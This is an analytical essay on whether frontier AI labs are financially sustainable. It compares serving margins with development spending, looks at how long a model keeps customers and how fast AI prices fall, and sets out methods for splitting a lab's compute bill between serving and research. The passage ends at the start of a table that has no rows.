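# Inference costs, training spending and the financial sustainability of frontier AI labs

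## The two costs and the argument that links them

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models among the most capable available and sell access to them. The best-known independent labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are part of much larger companies. A lab's main resource is compute, the use of specialised chips and data centres that it rents or owns. Labs use some of their compute for inference, which is running finished models to produce output for users, and the rest to develop new models.

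People disagree about whether frontier AI labs are financially sustainable, partly because they count different costs. A lab may look profitable when only inference is counted but show heavy losses when the cost of developing new models is added. Reporting both figures may not be enough, because the costs may depend on each other. If customers leave when a better model appears, a lab will keep earning income from its current model only while it continues to develop new ones.

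### How a lab earns

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces most of the labs' revenue to two products. Businesses pay by usage for access to an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to a model. Consumers and office workers subscribe to apps such as ChatGPT at a fixed price per person. Licensing deals, like the one that lets Microsoft put OpenAI's models in its own products, are less common.

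API customers pay by the token, a piece of text that can be as short as a character or as long as a word. In English, 100 tokens make about 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Input tokens (what the customer sends) and output tokens (what the model generates) usually have different prices. Anthropic's most capable generally available model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. A customer who sends a 3,000-word contract (about 4,000 tokens) and gets back a 600-word summary (about 800) pays 3.2 cents for the input and 3.2 cents for the output. Input that the system has already processed and can reuse costs $0.20 per million tokens.

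The visible text can be a small part of the bill because many models work through a problem in reasoning tokens before they answer. OpenAI charges for these tokens as output, although the customer never sees them. If the summary took 3,000 reasoning tokens, charging for them at Fable's output price would raise the total from 6.4 cents to 18.4 cents.

Subscriptions work differently because the fee is fixed while the cost grows with every request. In January 2026 OpenAI charged $8, $20 or $200 a month for its three consumer plans, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Introduces Lower-Priced Subscription Tier, Ads Coming Soon* (2026). Labs cap use to limit their costs. Anthropic's Max plan, for example, has a five-hour limit, a weekly limit and a separate weekly limit for Fable. Free users pay no fee, and OpenAI announced tests of advertising in *Introducing ChatGPT Go* to help pay for the free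 tier and the cheapest plan.

Some subscribers get far more than they pay for. In *AI inference is obviously profitable*, the blogger Sean Goedecke says that work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would cost ten times the subscription price through the API, and he thinks such plans almost certainly lose money. But the lab's own cost is lower than the API price. If the API price were five times the cost of serving the work, a subscriber who used the full allowance would cost the lab twice the fee, while one who used less than half the allowance would still be profitable.

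### What serving a model consumes

A model can process a whole prompt in one parallel pass, but it generates output one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must read the entire model and the stored record of the conversation from high-bandwidth memory, the fast, scarce memory attached to AI chips. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) gives this as the reason output costs five or six times as much as input on several leading models. Operators group requests into batches because one read of the model can serve many customers at once. A busy chip produces tokens much more cheaply than a half-idle one, so the cost of a token depends on how many people are using the service.

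Goedecke gives a rough calculation of the cost of running a model with 70 billion parameters on four Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip, producing about 2 million tokens an hour. Power and cooling cost about 13 cents per million tokens. The chips cost $20,000 each, which over five years comes to $1.80 an hour for all four, or 90 cents per million tokens. The total of about a dollar is a poor guide to the actual cost of frontier models, because nobody outside the labs knows how large they are. The more useful result is that nearly nine-tenths of the cost is for chips, many of which a lab could also use for research.

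Serving cost, from here on, means everything a lab spends on inference for its users, paying and free.

### What development includes

In *How the Economics of Inference Can Maximize AI Value*, an article for the chipmaker Nvidia, Aubrey describes pretraining as "essentially a one-time cost". Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns patterns from a very large body of data. It is usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the kinds of attempt that score well. Aubrey's description is fair for any single model, because a lab pays to train it once, however many people then use it.

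The run that produces the released model is only a small part of the spending, though. Labs first run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data (training material that models write), test ideas that fail, and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final runs' share of all research and development compute spending at three companies. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, when its research compute cost about $5 billion. At two much smaller Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax, it was 12.3% and 22.6%. These estimates have wide margins of error.

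Development spending covers experiments, failed runs, data, final training runs and research staff salaries. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $72 million on staff, not all of whom were researchers, and $183 million on research compute, according to the research group Epoch AI.

### Two margins from one set of accounts

A hypothetical lab has $100 million of revenue in a year. It spends $40 million on serving and $50 million on development, of which $35 million goes to compute and the rest goes to researchers and data. Sales, offices and administration cost another $25 million.

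| Measure | Calculation ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serving margin | (100 − 40) ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Operating margin | (100 − 40 − 50 − 25) ÷ 100 | −15% |
| Serving share of all costs | 40 ÷ 115 | 35% |
| Serving share of the compute bill | 40 ÷ 75 | 53% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 100 ÷ 75 | 1.33 |
| Break-even serving margin | (50 + 25) ÷ 100 | 75% |

The serving margin is the share of revenue left after serving cost, close to what accountants call gross margin. The operating margin is the share left after all operating costs, including development. This lab has a serving margin of 60% and an operating margin of -15%. Its break-even serving margin, the level at which revenue would cover all costs, is 75%, so 60% is too low for this lab even though it would be a good margin for many businesses.

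Anthropic reports its revenue per dollar of compute as "compute efficiency" in its S-1, the share prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a figure of 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026, up from less than 0.70 at the end of 2025, based on second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion. Treating the whole compute bill as serving cost would give a margin of 52%. But the research firm Sacra points out that the ratio includes spending beyond serving customers, so the serving margin should be higher.

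### The argument that serving cost is not enough

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure": a lab has to earn its money from a model before rivals or successors make it obsolete. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Customers pay a premium for a model at or near the frontier.
2. The premium on any particular model fades within months, as rivals release better models and cheaper ones catch up.
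3. A lab that wants to go on earning the premium must therefore keep developing models, which makes development a recurring cost.
4. The lab must pay that cost out of what remains of revenue after serving, or persuade investors to pay it.

If all four hold, a good serving margin cannot show by itself that a lab will last.

In support of the first premise, the investment firm Activant Capital observes that leading performance still commands a premium that open-source models cannot capture. The second premise concerns model tenure, or how long a model remains its maker's main product. Sevilla and colleagues put GPT-5's tenure at about four months. It may have been this short partly because of how labs spend their research money. Denain and Wu note that if most of that money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can get similar results for much less. The three companies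 they examine provide only weak evidence that this happens.

Step 3 has a gap, because a lab might keep its customers with something other than a better model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* mentions one possibility, better integrations with other software, alongside the pressure to keep improving. Anthropic seems to think this pressure is decisive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic is raising money to develop models, so it has an obvious reason to call development essential. This is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic plans to do than of what would happen if it stopped.

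The fourth step is mostly accounting, though a lab inside Google or Meta can also draw on its parent's other businesses. A lab making losses is not necessarily in trouble, because investors can sensibly fund development for years if they expect income from serving models to cover it later. But they do need that expectation, so funding eventually depends on what customers pay.

### The case for judging serving on its own

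Goedecke argues that AI products would survive if the investors' money ran out. His best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters so that any company can run them and sell access. Companies selling access to the same model compete on price and have no training to pay for, so their prices should be close to the cost of serving it. OpenAI and Anthropic charge several times more. Unless their models are also several times more expensive to run, which outsiders cannot check, they make a good profit on each request.

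He adds that only a lab has to pay for training out of that profit. If OpenAI or Anthropic went bankrupt, whoever bought the rights to their models could keep selling access without a research budget.

On this view, development is an investment that a lab chooses to make and could cut. *How to think about AI company finances* (Lee, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coffee chain. A cup sells for $4 and uses $2 of beans. Each new shop loses $5,500 in its first month, breaks even at around a year and makes good money after that. The owner opens one shop, two more a year later and four more the year after, and the chain's loss in the opening months grows from $5,500 to $10,500 to $14,500. These losses come from opening shops, and the chain becomes profitable when openings slow down, though an analyst might conclude from the growing losses that it is doomed. Slowing growth would not have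 made MoviePass, a cinema subscription company, profitable. In the first half of 2018 it collected $121 million from subscribers and paid $313 million for their tickets, so each additional customer increased its losses.

Labs may also resemble the coffee chain in losing money partly because they are growing fast. A lab with a 50% serving margin could spend as much on compute for development as for serving and still cover its compute bill. Rapid growth upsets that balance because the lab uses this year's revenue to develop models for next year's much larger market. If growth levelled off, the loss could shrink without any change in prices.

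The objection can also be extended to the whole industry. If all labs lost their training funding at once, none would soon face a better rival. Existing models would stay current for longer, and their makers could pay for slower improvements out of the revenue. The race would then threaten particular companies but not the supply of AI. This seems right about supply but less reassuring about profits, because several companies selling similar models would undercut one another, as Goedecke expects the sellers of open-weight models to do.

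The coffee chain also has an advantage that a lab may lack, because Lee's first shop keeps earning after the chain stops opening new ones. If a model's customers leave within months, a lab that cut development would lose the revenue that was supposed to make it profitable. Goedecke himself describes the labs as trying to stay alive in a "training arms race". He makes a strong case that the models will survive, but a much weaker one that their makers will. The two sides disagree about how much revenue a lab would keep, and for how long, if it stopped developing new models.

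### Which questions need both costs

Serving cost is enough to tell whether a lab sells a particular query at a loss, as MoviePass did with movie tickets, and whether the lab should keep an existing model online. The lab can't recover the money it spent on development by switching the model off, so it should keep the model running as long as revenue exceeds the serving cost and the chips have no better use. A buyer of a bankrupt lab's models would make the same calculation, since it would already have spent the purchase price.

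Whether the company can last also depends on development spending, how long each model earns revenue, and compute commitments, which are contracts to buy future compute. Labs often have to pay for this compute even if they don't use it. Of the infrastructure contracts that Tully describes in Anthropic's S-1, 70% by value are non-cancellable. Customers who wonder if today's prices will hold also need to consider both costs, because a lab can make money on every request and still charge too little to pay for its next model.

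The first question about any lab is whether it could stop developing new models, because a lab that could keep selling its existing models would need little more than a good serving margin. If it could not stop, an analyst needs to split its compute bill between serving and development, measure its serving margin, compare each model's earnings with its development cost, and read the company's accounts for a full year. The analyst can then use those figures to work out what prices must cover and how large a fall in revenue the lab could survive.

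## Checking whether a lab can afford to stop training

A lab can afford to stop developing models if the profit from its existing ones would shrink slowly. That depends on when a better model, or an equally good one for less money, becomes available and how many customers would switch to it. Outsiders can estimate when such a model will appear. It is harder to estimate how many customers would switch, because the leading labs keep releasing models, so there is no revenue data from one that has stopped.

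An analyst can start with the lab's main line of business, such as programming, and estimate how long a rival or a cheaper model would take to match the lab's best model. The analyst can then group revenue by how easily customers can leave. A developer who pays by the token can switch at any time, while a bank with an annual contract can't. If the lab publishes its revenue by model, the analyst can also see how fast customers left older models. From this, the analyst can roughly estimate how much revenue the lab would lose each month if it stopped training, and compare that with the development spending it would save.

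### How fast a fixed level of capability gets cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how the price of a given level of performance changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They took archived token prices from the cheapest provider of each model and multiplied them by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The result is the cost of running the whole test, so it includes the extra reasoning tokens that newer models generate. They then fitted this equation:

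log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

Performance here is the logit of the score, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the rate at which price changes for models with the same score. The main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since buyers would have little reason to choose it.

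| Benchmark | Subject | Price falls each year by a factor of | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software engineering estimate matters because programming is central to Anthropic's business, but it uses only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall in prices. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7 in the lowest, so frontier labs sell the kind of models that lose their value fastest.

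Other methods give very different rates. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. The estimate draws on five benchmarks, as Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of a token, adjusted for the model's quality, fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly by half. The price of any one model fell by only about 10% a year, and the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions models were suspected of having seen in training changed its estimated rate of decline by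 0.49 log points a year.

A lab that stopped training would have to compete on price with an ageing product. The hypothetical lab in the previous section spends $40 on serving for every $100 of revenue. If it cut its prices in step with the market and its serving cost stayed the same, its serving margin would reach zero once prices had fallen by 60%, which would take about seven months at the GPQA Diamond rate and fifteen months at Zhu's. Cheaper hardware would delay this, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute more of the fall to algorithmic progress, which includes better training data and model designs. A lab without new models would miss much of that progress.

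In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that falling costs protect the leading labs from open-weight competitors, because the labs' own models get cheaper too. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. But Luna is a new model, so only a lab that keeps developing models gets this protection.

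### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models could undercut the prices of a lab that has stopped training. Epoch AI measures how far they trail the best closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the first months of 2026 they were four months, or 8 points, behind on average. The average lag was around three months in October 2025, so the gap has not been closing steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags in particular skills: six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

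Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measure how long open-weight models take to match a particular closed model in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* This is closer to the position of a lab that has stopped training, since its best model would no longer improve. Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. In the previous generation, when labs were first building reasoning models, catching up took 8.5 months. On these figures, a lab that stopped today would have around half a year before an open-weight model matched its best one.

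Another leading lab could match it much sooner. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. About a week later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it at the top of Epoch AI's index. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place with GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon level with Claude Fable 5.1. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, down from every 120 days in the previous generation.

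Two models with the same overall score may be good at different things. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank Astra's successor first on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks but call it bad at software engineering. A lab that stopped training while it had the best programming model might therefore keep programmers as customers for longer than the overall index suggests.

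### What customers spend on older models

The most direct evidence on customers comes from 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, which reports a discussion of Anthropic's prospectus at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. Jordan Nanos of the firm said about 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models released since April. At first sight, that suggests a lab without new models would lose most of its income within months.

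Much of that 80% would have come about without any customer switching, because Anthropic was growing so fast. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) gives its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion. Subtracting $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $16.8 billion for the third leaves about $4.8 billion for the first, all of it from models released before April. If customers had kept spending $4.8 billion a quarter on those models, and all the growth had gone to newer ones, the newer models would still have brought in 71% of third-quarter revenue.

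In the same figures, revenue from the older models fell from $4.8 billion in the first quarter to about $3.4 billion in the third, a drop of 30% in six months, or roughly 6% a month. The fall from their peak was probably steeper, since their revenue may have kept growing into April. But many of these customers presumably moved to a newer Claude model, and some would have stayed with the old one if Anthropic had offered nothing else. The figures don't show how many customers wanted a better model, whichever lab made it, and how many simply took Anthropic's latest.

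Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is weaker evidence. Revenue rose by 45%, after more than doubling in the second quarter. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. People disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. But Mowshowitz also mentions problems with data retention for Fable, and claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. One quarter of data is not enough to tell these causes apart. Growth of 45% in three months also suggests that customers don't leave a lab as soon as its models look second-best.

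### Why some customers would stay

Large companies are slow to change models. Nanos pointed out that Fortune 500 companies that buy through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, have to certify a new model internally before they use it, while start-ups switch more freely. Contracts also discourage switching. One participant in the discussion thought OpenAI would struggle to win over companies that had already committed large prepayments to Anthropic, and others thought long contracts would help OpenAI keep its own customers. Certification and contracts would give a lab that stopped training a period of fairly safe income, though customers could still leave when their contracts ended.

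The products built around a model may keep customers for longer. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though the open-weight Kimi K3 scored higher on the benchmarks they chose. They attribute some of this preference to products such as Claude Code, and much of the rest to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work. A lab could keep improving its products without training another model, but an older model would limit what those products could do.

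Many users also don't need the best model. Kan and colleagues say that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, and participants in the SemiAnalysis discussion said that some companies limit certain staff to Sonnet, a cheaper Claude model. These users would not leave a lab just because a rival released a better model.

Customers might leave for something cheaper if a lab stopped training. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models, open-weight models supplied about 70% of paid tokens in October 2026, according to Nicolas. Closed models still received 72% of the spending because their average price per token was 6.2 times as high, up from 4.3 times in January. Nicolas's explanation is that labs have newer models to sell by the time open-weight models catch up, so the premium passes from each closed model to the next. If so, a lab without a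 newer model would have to give up the premium to keep its users. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, so their behavior probably shows how fast a lab could lose revenue at worst, rather than how an average customer would respond.

### An example of a lab that stops

The hypothetical lab from the previous section has a serving profit (revenue minus serving cost) of $60 million a year, or $5 million a month. It spends $50 million a year on development and $25 million on sales, offices and administration. Suppose its serving profit would stay steady if development continued, but would fall by a fixed percentage each month if development stopped. A fall of 5% a month is close to the rate for Anthropic's older models. At 20% a month, the profit would halve in about three months, as it might if most customers could switch freely.

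If serving profit falls by a fraction *d* each month, the total over the first three years, in millions of dollars, is 5 × (1 − (1 − *d*)³⁶) ÷ *d*.

| Over three years ($ million) | Profit falls 5% a month | Profit falls 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Serving profit after stopping | 84 | 25 |
| Serving profit given up | 96 | 155 |
| Development spending saved | 150 | 150 |
| Net gain from stopping | 54 | −5 |

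Over three years, stopping earns more than continuing unless the profit falls by more than about 17% a month. Stopping has such a large advantage because this lab spends $50 million a year to protect a yearly profit of $60 million. But if the lab were growing, with serving profit and development spending both doubling every year, continuing would bring in $10 million after development costs in the first year, $20 million in the second and $40 million in the third. That total of $70 million is still less than the $84 million from stopping in the slow case, but the lab would end up with a large and growing business instead of one earning less than $1 million a month.

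Stopping training can also be profitable for the owners even if it ends the company. Sales, offices and administration cost about $2.1 million a month. The serving profit would cover this for 18 months in the slow case and four months in the fast case, after which the lab would have to cut those costs too.

The calculation assumes that the lab can stop paying for development as soon as development ends. Of the $50 million, $35 million goes to compute. If the lab had committed to that compute for three years and could neither cancel it nor find another use for it, stopping would save only $45 million over those years, and the lab would lose money by stopping even in the slow case.

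### If every lab slowed down together

In this example, customers leave because rivals keep improving, so a rule that slowed every lab at once would remove part of their reason to leave. Amodei (2026) outlines such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but wants limits on how quickly AI can improve AI. The law would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. It has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, a delay reported by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

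A lab could still sell its new model during the wait and use older tools to work on the next one, so the rule would probably delay each generation by less than the full 60 to 90 days. Even the full delay would only weaken the link between the two costs. A model that would have been the lab's main product for four months would keep that role for six or seven, and at the same monthly profit it would earn 50% to 75% more before its successor arrived. Whether development also became cheaper would depend on what the lab did during the wait, since it would still be paying its researchers and might use its chips for other experiments.

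How much a lab gains from halting development depends on whether its rivals halt too. Suppose the hypothetical lab stops for three months, saving $12.5 million, and then starts again. If its rivals carry on and its serving profit falls by 20% a month, it earns $12.2 million from serving during the halt instead of $15 million. It then restarts with a serving profit of $2.6 million a month instead of $5 million, and unless customers come back, the lower profit uses up the rest of the saving in about four months. If every lab halts and customers stay where they are, the lab saves the same $12.5 million and loses no serving profit.

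A slowdown shared by all labs would also have financial costs. Labs could still compete on price, and they might lose some growth because customers may spend more as models improve. According to the SemiAnalysis discussion, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. If better models caused part of that increase, slower progress would reduce spending growth for every lab.

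The rule would also have to cover enough of the labs' competitors. If open-weight developers were exempt and kept up their pace, a single delay of 60 to 90 days would use up half to three-quarters of a four-month lead. The loss might be smaller, because these developers catch up partly by working out what the leading labs have done, and would have less to copy. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China, where many of the strongest open-weight models come from. But White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world were struggling to agree on a response when the first essay appeared in September.

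Labs would not benefit equally from a common slowdown either, because it tends to preserve existing positions, which suits a leader better than a lab trying to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that the company asking for a slowdown was the one winning the race. Even so, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the idea. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but he runs the company, which has an interest in being trusted.

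A lab has most reason to avoid slowing down alone. In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The training delay a month later went slightly further. It will not show much about customer loyalty, because six weeks is less than the average gap between releases. Investors did not seem worried. Parekh, citing Reuters, says that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or thought that a rule for every lab had become more likely.

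## Dividing the computing bill between serving and development

A lab that has to keep developing models pays for compute both to develop them and to serve them to users, and few labs publish how much they spend on each. An outsider can estimate the split by starting with the total bill, finding where the company records it in its accounts, and reclassifying any costs that are in the wrong category. A cost belongs to serving if the lab would still have to pay it to keep its existing models running for users after development ended. Otherwise it belongs to development.

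### From the accounts to a first split

Companies usually report their costs under cost of revenue (what they spend to deliver the product), research and development, sales and marketing, and administration. Compute can appear under any of these. The hypothetical lab from the earlier sections has a compute bill of $75 million. Suppose it records $30 million for serving paying customers under cost of revenue and $37 million under research and development. It records the other $8 million, for serving free users, under sales and marketing because free use attracts subscribers.

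Counting only cost of revenue as serving would give a serving share of 40%. But the $8 million also pays for running finished models for users, so it counts as serving too. Suppose another $2 million, recorded under research, pays for safeguard classifiers, models that check requests for misuse. The lab needs these for as long as it has users, so this $2 million also counts as serving. Serving then costs $40 million and development $35 million, for a serving share of 53%.

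Labs spend much of their research budgets on things other than compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's research and development expenses at $19 billion in 2025, of which about $8 billion went to compute. Counting the whole $19 billion as compute would give a figure higher than the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on compute for all purposes.

Cost of revenue can also include the cost of unrelated products. SpaceX, which owns the lab formerly called xAI, reports the lab's results together with those of the social network X. Epoch AI presumes that most of their combined $1.7 billion cost of revenue in 2024 went on running X. The change from 2024 to 2025 is a little more informative. Spending on infrastructure and cloud computing rose by $1.44 billion under research and by $412 million under cost of revenue, so research accounted for 78% of the increase.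 That share excludes depreciation of SpaceX's own AI chips, which rose by $1.67 billion and which the company lists separately.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to Claude on their platforms and keep a share of the revenue. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud companies' share under sales and marketing. That share, reportedly $360 million in 2025, is a selling cost, so it is excluded from the compute split. Anthropic also pays for the chips that handle these customers' requests, and that cost belongs to serving.

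OpenAI had a different arrangement with Microsoft. Before 2026 it recorded only 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's platform, and it did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI thinks those chips may have amounted to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own capacity. If they cost the same to run as OpenAI's own, including them could raise its serving share of compute in 2025 from about 50% to as much as 60%. Anthropic's share was about 40% with cloud sales included, and would be about 33% without them. The reported figures put the two labs 10 percentage points apart, but the gap would be about 17 points if cloud sales were excluded for both, and up to 20 if they were included for both.

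### Work that is hard to classify

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log every job they run and publish how much compute goes to each kind of work, so that outsiders can check whether a lab has slowed its research. The same log would provide most of the information needed to divide the computing bill, because it would separate inference for customers from inference inside the company and would count idle chips.

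Without such a log, an analyst has to decide how to classify several kinds of work that the accounts may not show. The table lists made-up costs for the hypothetical lab and shows how the serving share would change from 53% if each item alone were moved to the other side of the split.

| Item | Cost ($ million) | Starts under | Serving share if moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference for free users | 8 | Serving | 43% |
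| Answers to paying customers that the lab later trains on | 4 | Serving | 48% |
| Model output for reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 10 | Development | 67% |
| Testing new models | 2 | Development | 56% |
| Staff use of the lab's own models | 3 | Development | 57% |
| Idle reserved chips | 5 | Development | 60% |

Counting free use under serving makes sense because the chips do the same work for free users as for subscribers, and free users also bring in revenue if the lab shows them advertisements. It also makes labs easier to compare, since one lab may record the cost as marketing and another as cost of revenue. A company can still reasonably call free use a marketing expense, because some free users later subscribe. The choice between serving and marketing matters even more for margins.

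Reinforcement learning can cause a larger error, because the model uses inference to attempt its training tasks, just as it does to answer customers. Denain and Wu describe this kind of training as inference-heavy. Even if inference uses most of a lab's chips, a great deal of that inference could therefore be training. These attempts belong under development, because no user receives them and the lab would stop producing them if it stopped developing models. The same is true of synthetic data.

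Sometimes a lab trains on answers it has already given to customers. The lab would have had to produce those answers anyway, so their whole cost belongs to serving, and only the cost of training on them belongs to development. Dean and Larsen count producing such answers as research. In their made-up example, 64% of a company's compute goes to research that makes models more capable and another 2% to customer answers that the company later trains on, so they put research at 66%. Their method makes sense for checking a slowdown, where any contribution to a stronger model matters, but using it to divide the computing bill would understate the cost of serving customers.

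Testing a new model before its release is part of developing it. Tests that a lab would still need if it stopped development, such as checking that an existing model works properly on a new kind of chip, belong to serving.

How to classify staff use depends on what the staff are doing. A researcher who has Claude write code for an experiment is using compute for development, while an employee who uses it to answer customers' complaints would still need it if research ended. Anthropic published one relevant figure in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research took at least half of Anthropic's compute that week, AI-driven research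 took at least about 6% of the total. This isn't a direct measure of how much staff use Claude, because some of that compute may have gone to experiments that AI agents started, and the figure leaves out employees who don't work in research.

Idle chips include spares for replacing broken ones, machines that are out of service, and new equipment not yet in use. An analyst can assign idle chips to serving or development according to why the lab has them. Those kept for daily peaks in customer requests count as serving, while those idle between experiments count as development. If nobody outside the lab knows the reason, it may be better to leave them out of the split, which would give the hypothetical lab a serving share of 57%.

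Moving all four development items to serving would raise serving's share of the bill to 80%, while moving both serving items to development would lower it to 37%. Considering which costs would remain if development ended rules out most of that range. By that test, free use and customer answers belong in serving, and reinforcement learning and the testing of new models belong in development. Only staff use and idle chips remain in doubt, so the range narrows to between 53% and 64%.

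### How chips move between customers and research

Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can do either. A large training run is harder to move because it needs many chips with fast connections between them, while a lab can spread customers' requests over several smaller sites. Small experiments are easier to fit in wherever chips are free. A lab may also have no control over the chips that run its models on a cloud company's platform, which Epoch AI gives as a reason they might not count as the lab's own.

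Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has built software, a "proprietary orchestration layer", that assigns jobs to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several cloud companies. Anthropic told investors that the software took years of heavy investment to build, keeps costs down and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. A lab with such software could also run experiments at night on chips that customers aren't using, then return them to serving in the morning. The total bill would stay the same, but the shares spent on serving and development would change from hour to hour.

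Many compute contracts last for years, so a lab can't always get more chips when it wants them. When it can't, giving an hour of chip time to research can mean taking it from customers. Suppose that hour costs $2 and would bring in $5 from customers. If customers want more than the lab can supply, using the hour for an experiment costs the lab $5 in lost revenue, even though its accounts show $2 of research spending. If the chip would otherwise be idle, the experiment costs almost nothing extra, since the lab has already paid the $2.

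Serving customers has a hidden cost too, because it delays research. That cost doesn't appear in the accounts for the year. It comes later, if the next model is late or less capable than it could have been, and it may be larger when researchers are more productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model of progress in AI software, which Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

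progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, the progress from one more hour of compute is proportional to (labour ÷ research compute)^0.55, where labour includes work by both people and AI. If AI tools double research labour, that extra hour becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as valuable. The lab would have to double its research compute to bring that value back to its original level. A lab whose own AI makes its researchers more productive therefore has a reason to move chips from serving customers to research, or to rent more. The exact exponents are assumptions, but the conclusion depends only on researchers getting more done when they have more compute to test their ideas.

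Because serving and development can use the same chips, it can also be unclear which chips customers are paying for. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.72 in the third, and Sacra reports that the company attributed this mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. Suppose a lab gets half its chip-hours at $2 from long contracts and half at $4 from short ones, and uses half the total to serve customers. Serving accounts for 33% of the bill if the analyst assigns it the $2 chip-hours, 67% if it gets the $4 ones, and 50% at the average price. The average is the fairest choice when the lab can run either kind of work on either set of chips, because serving and development both contribute to the shortage that made it rent the expensive ones. It would be less fair if the lab had rented the extra chips for a single training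 run.

### What the reported splits show

The figures below show serving as a share of compute spending, excluding researchers' salaries. Their definitions differ, and the serving costs in the first and last rows are rougher than the rest.

| Lab and period | Compute bill | Serving cost | Serving share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
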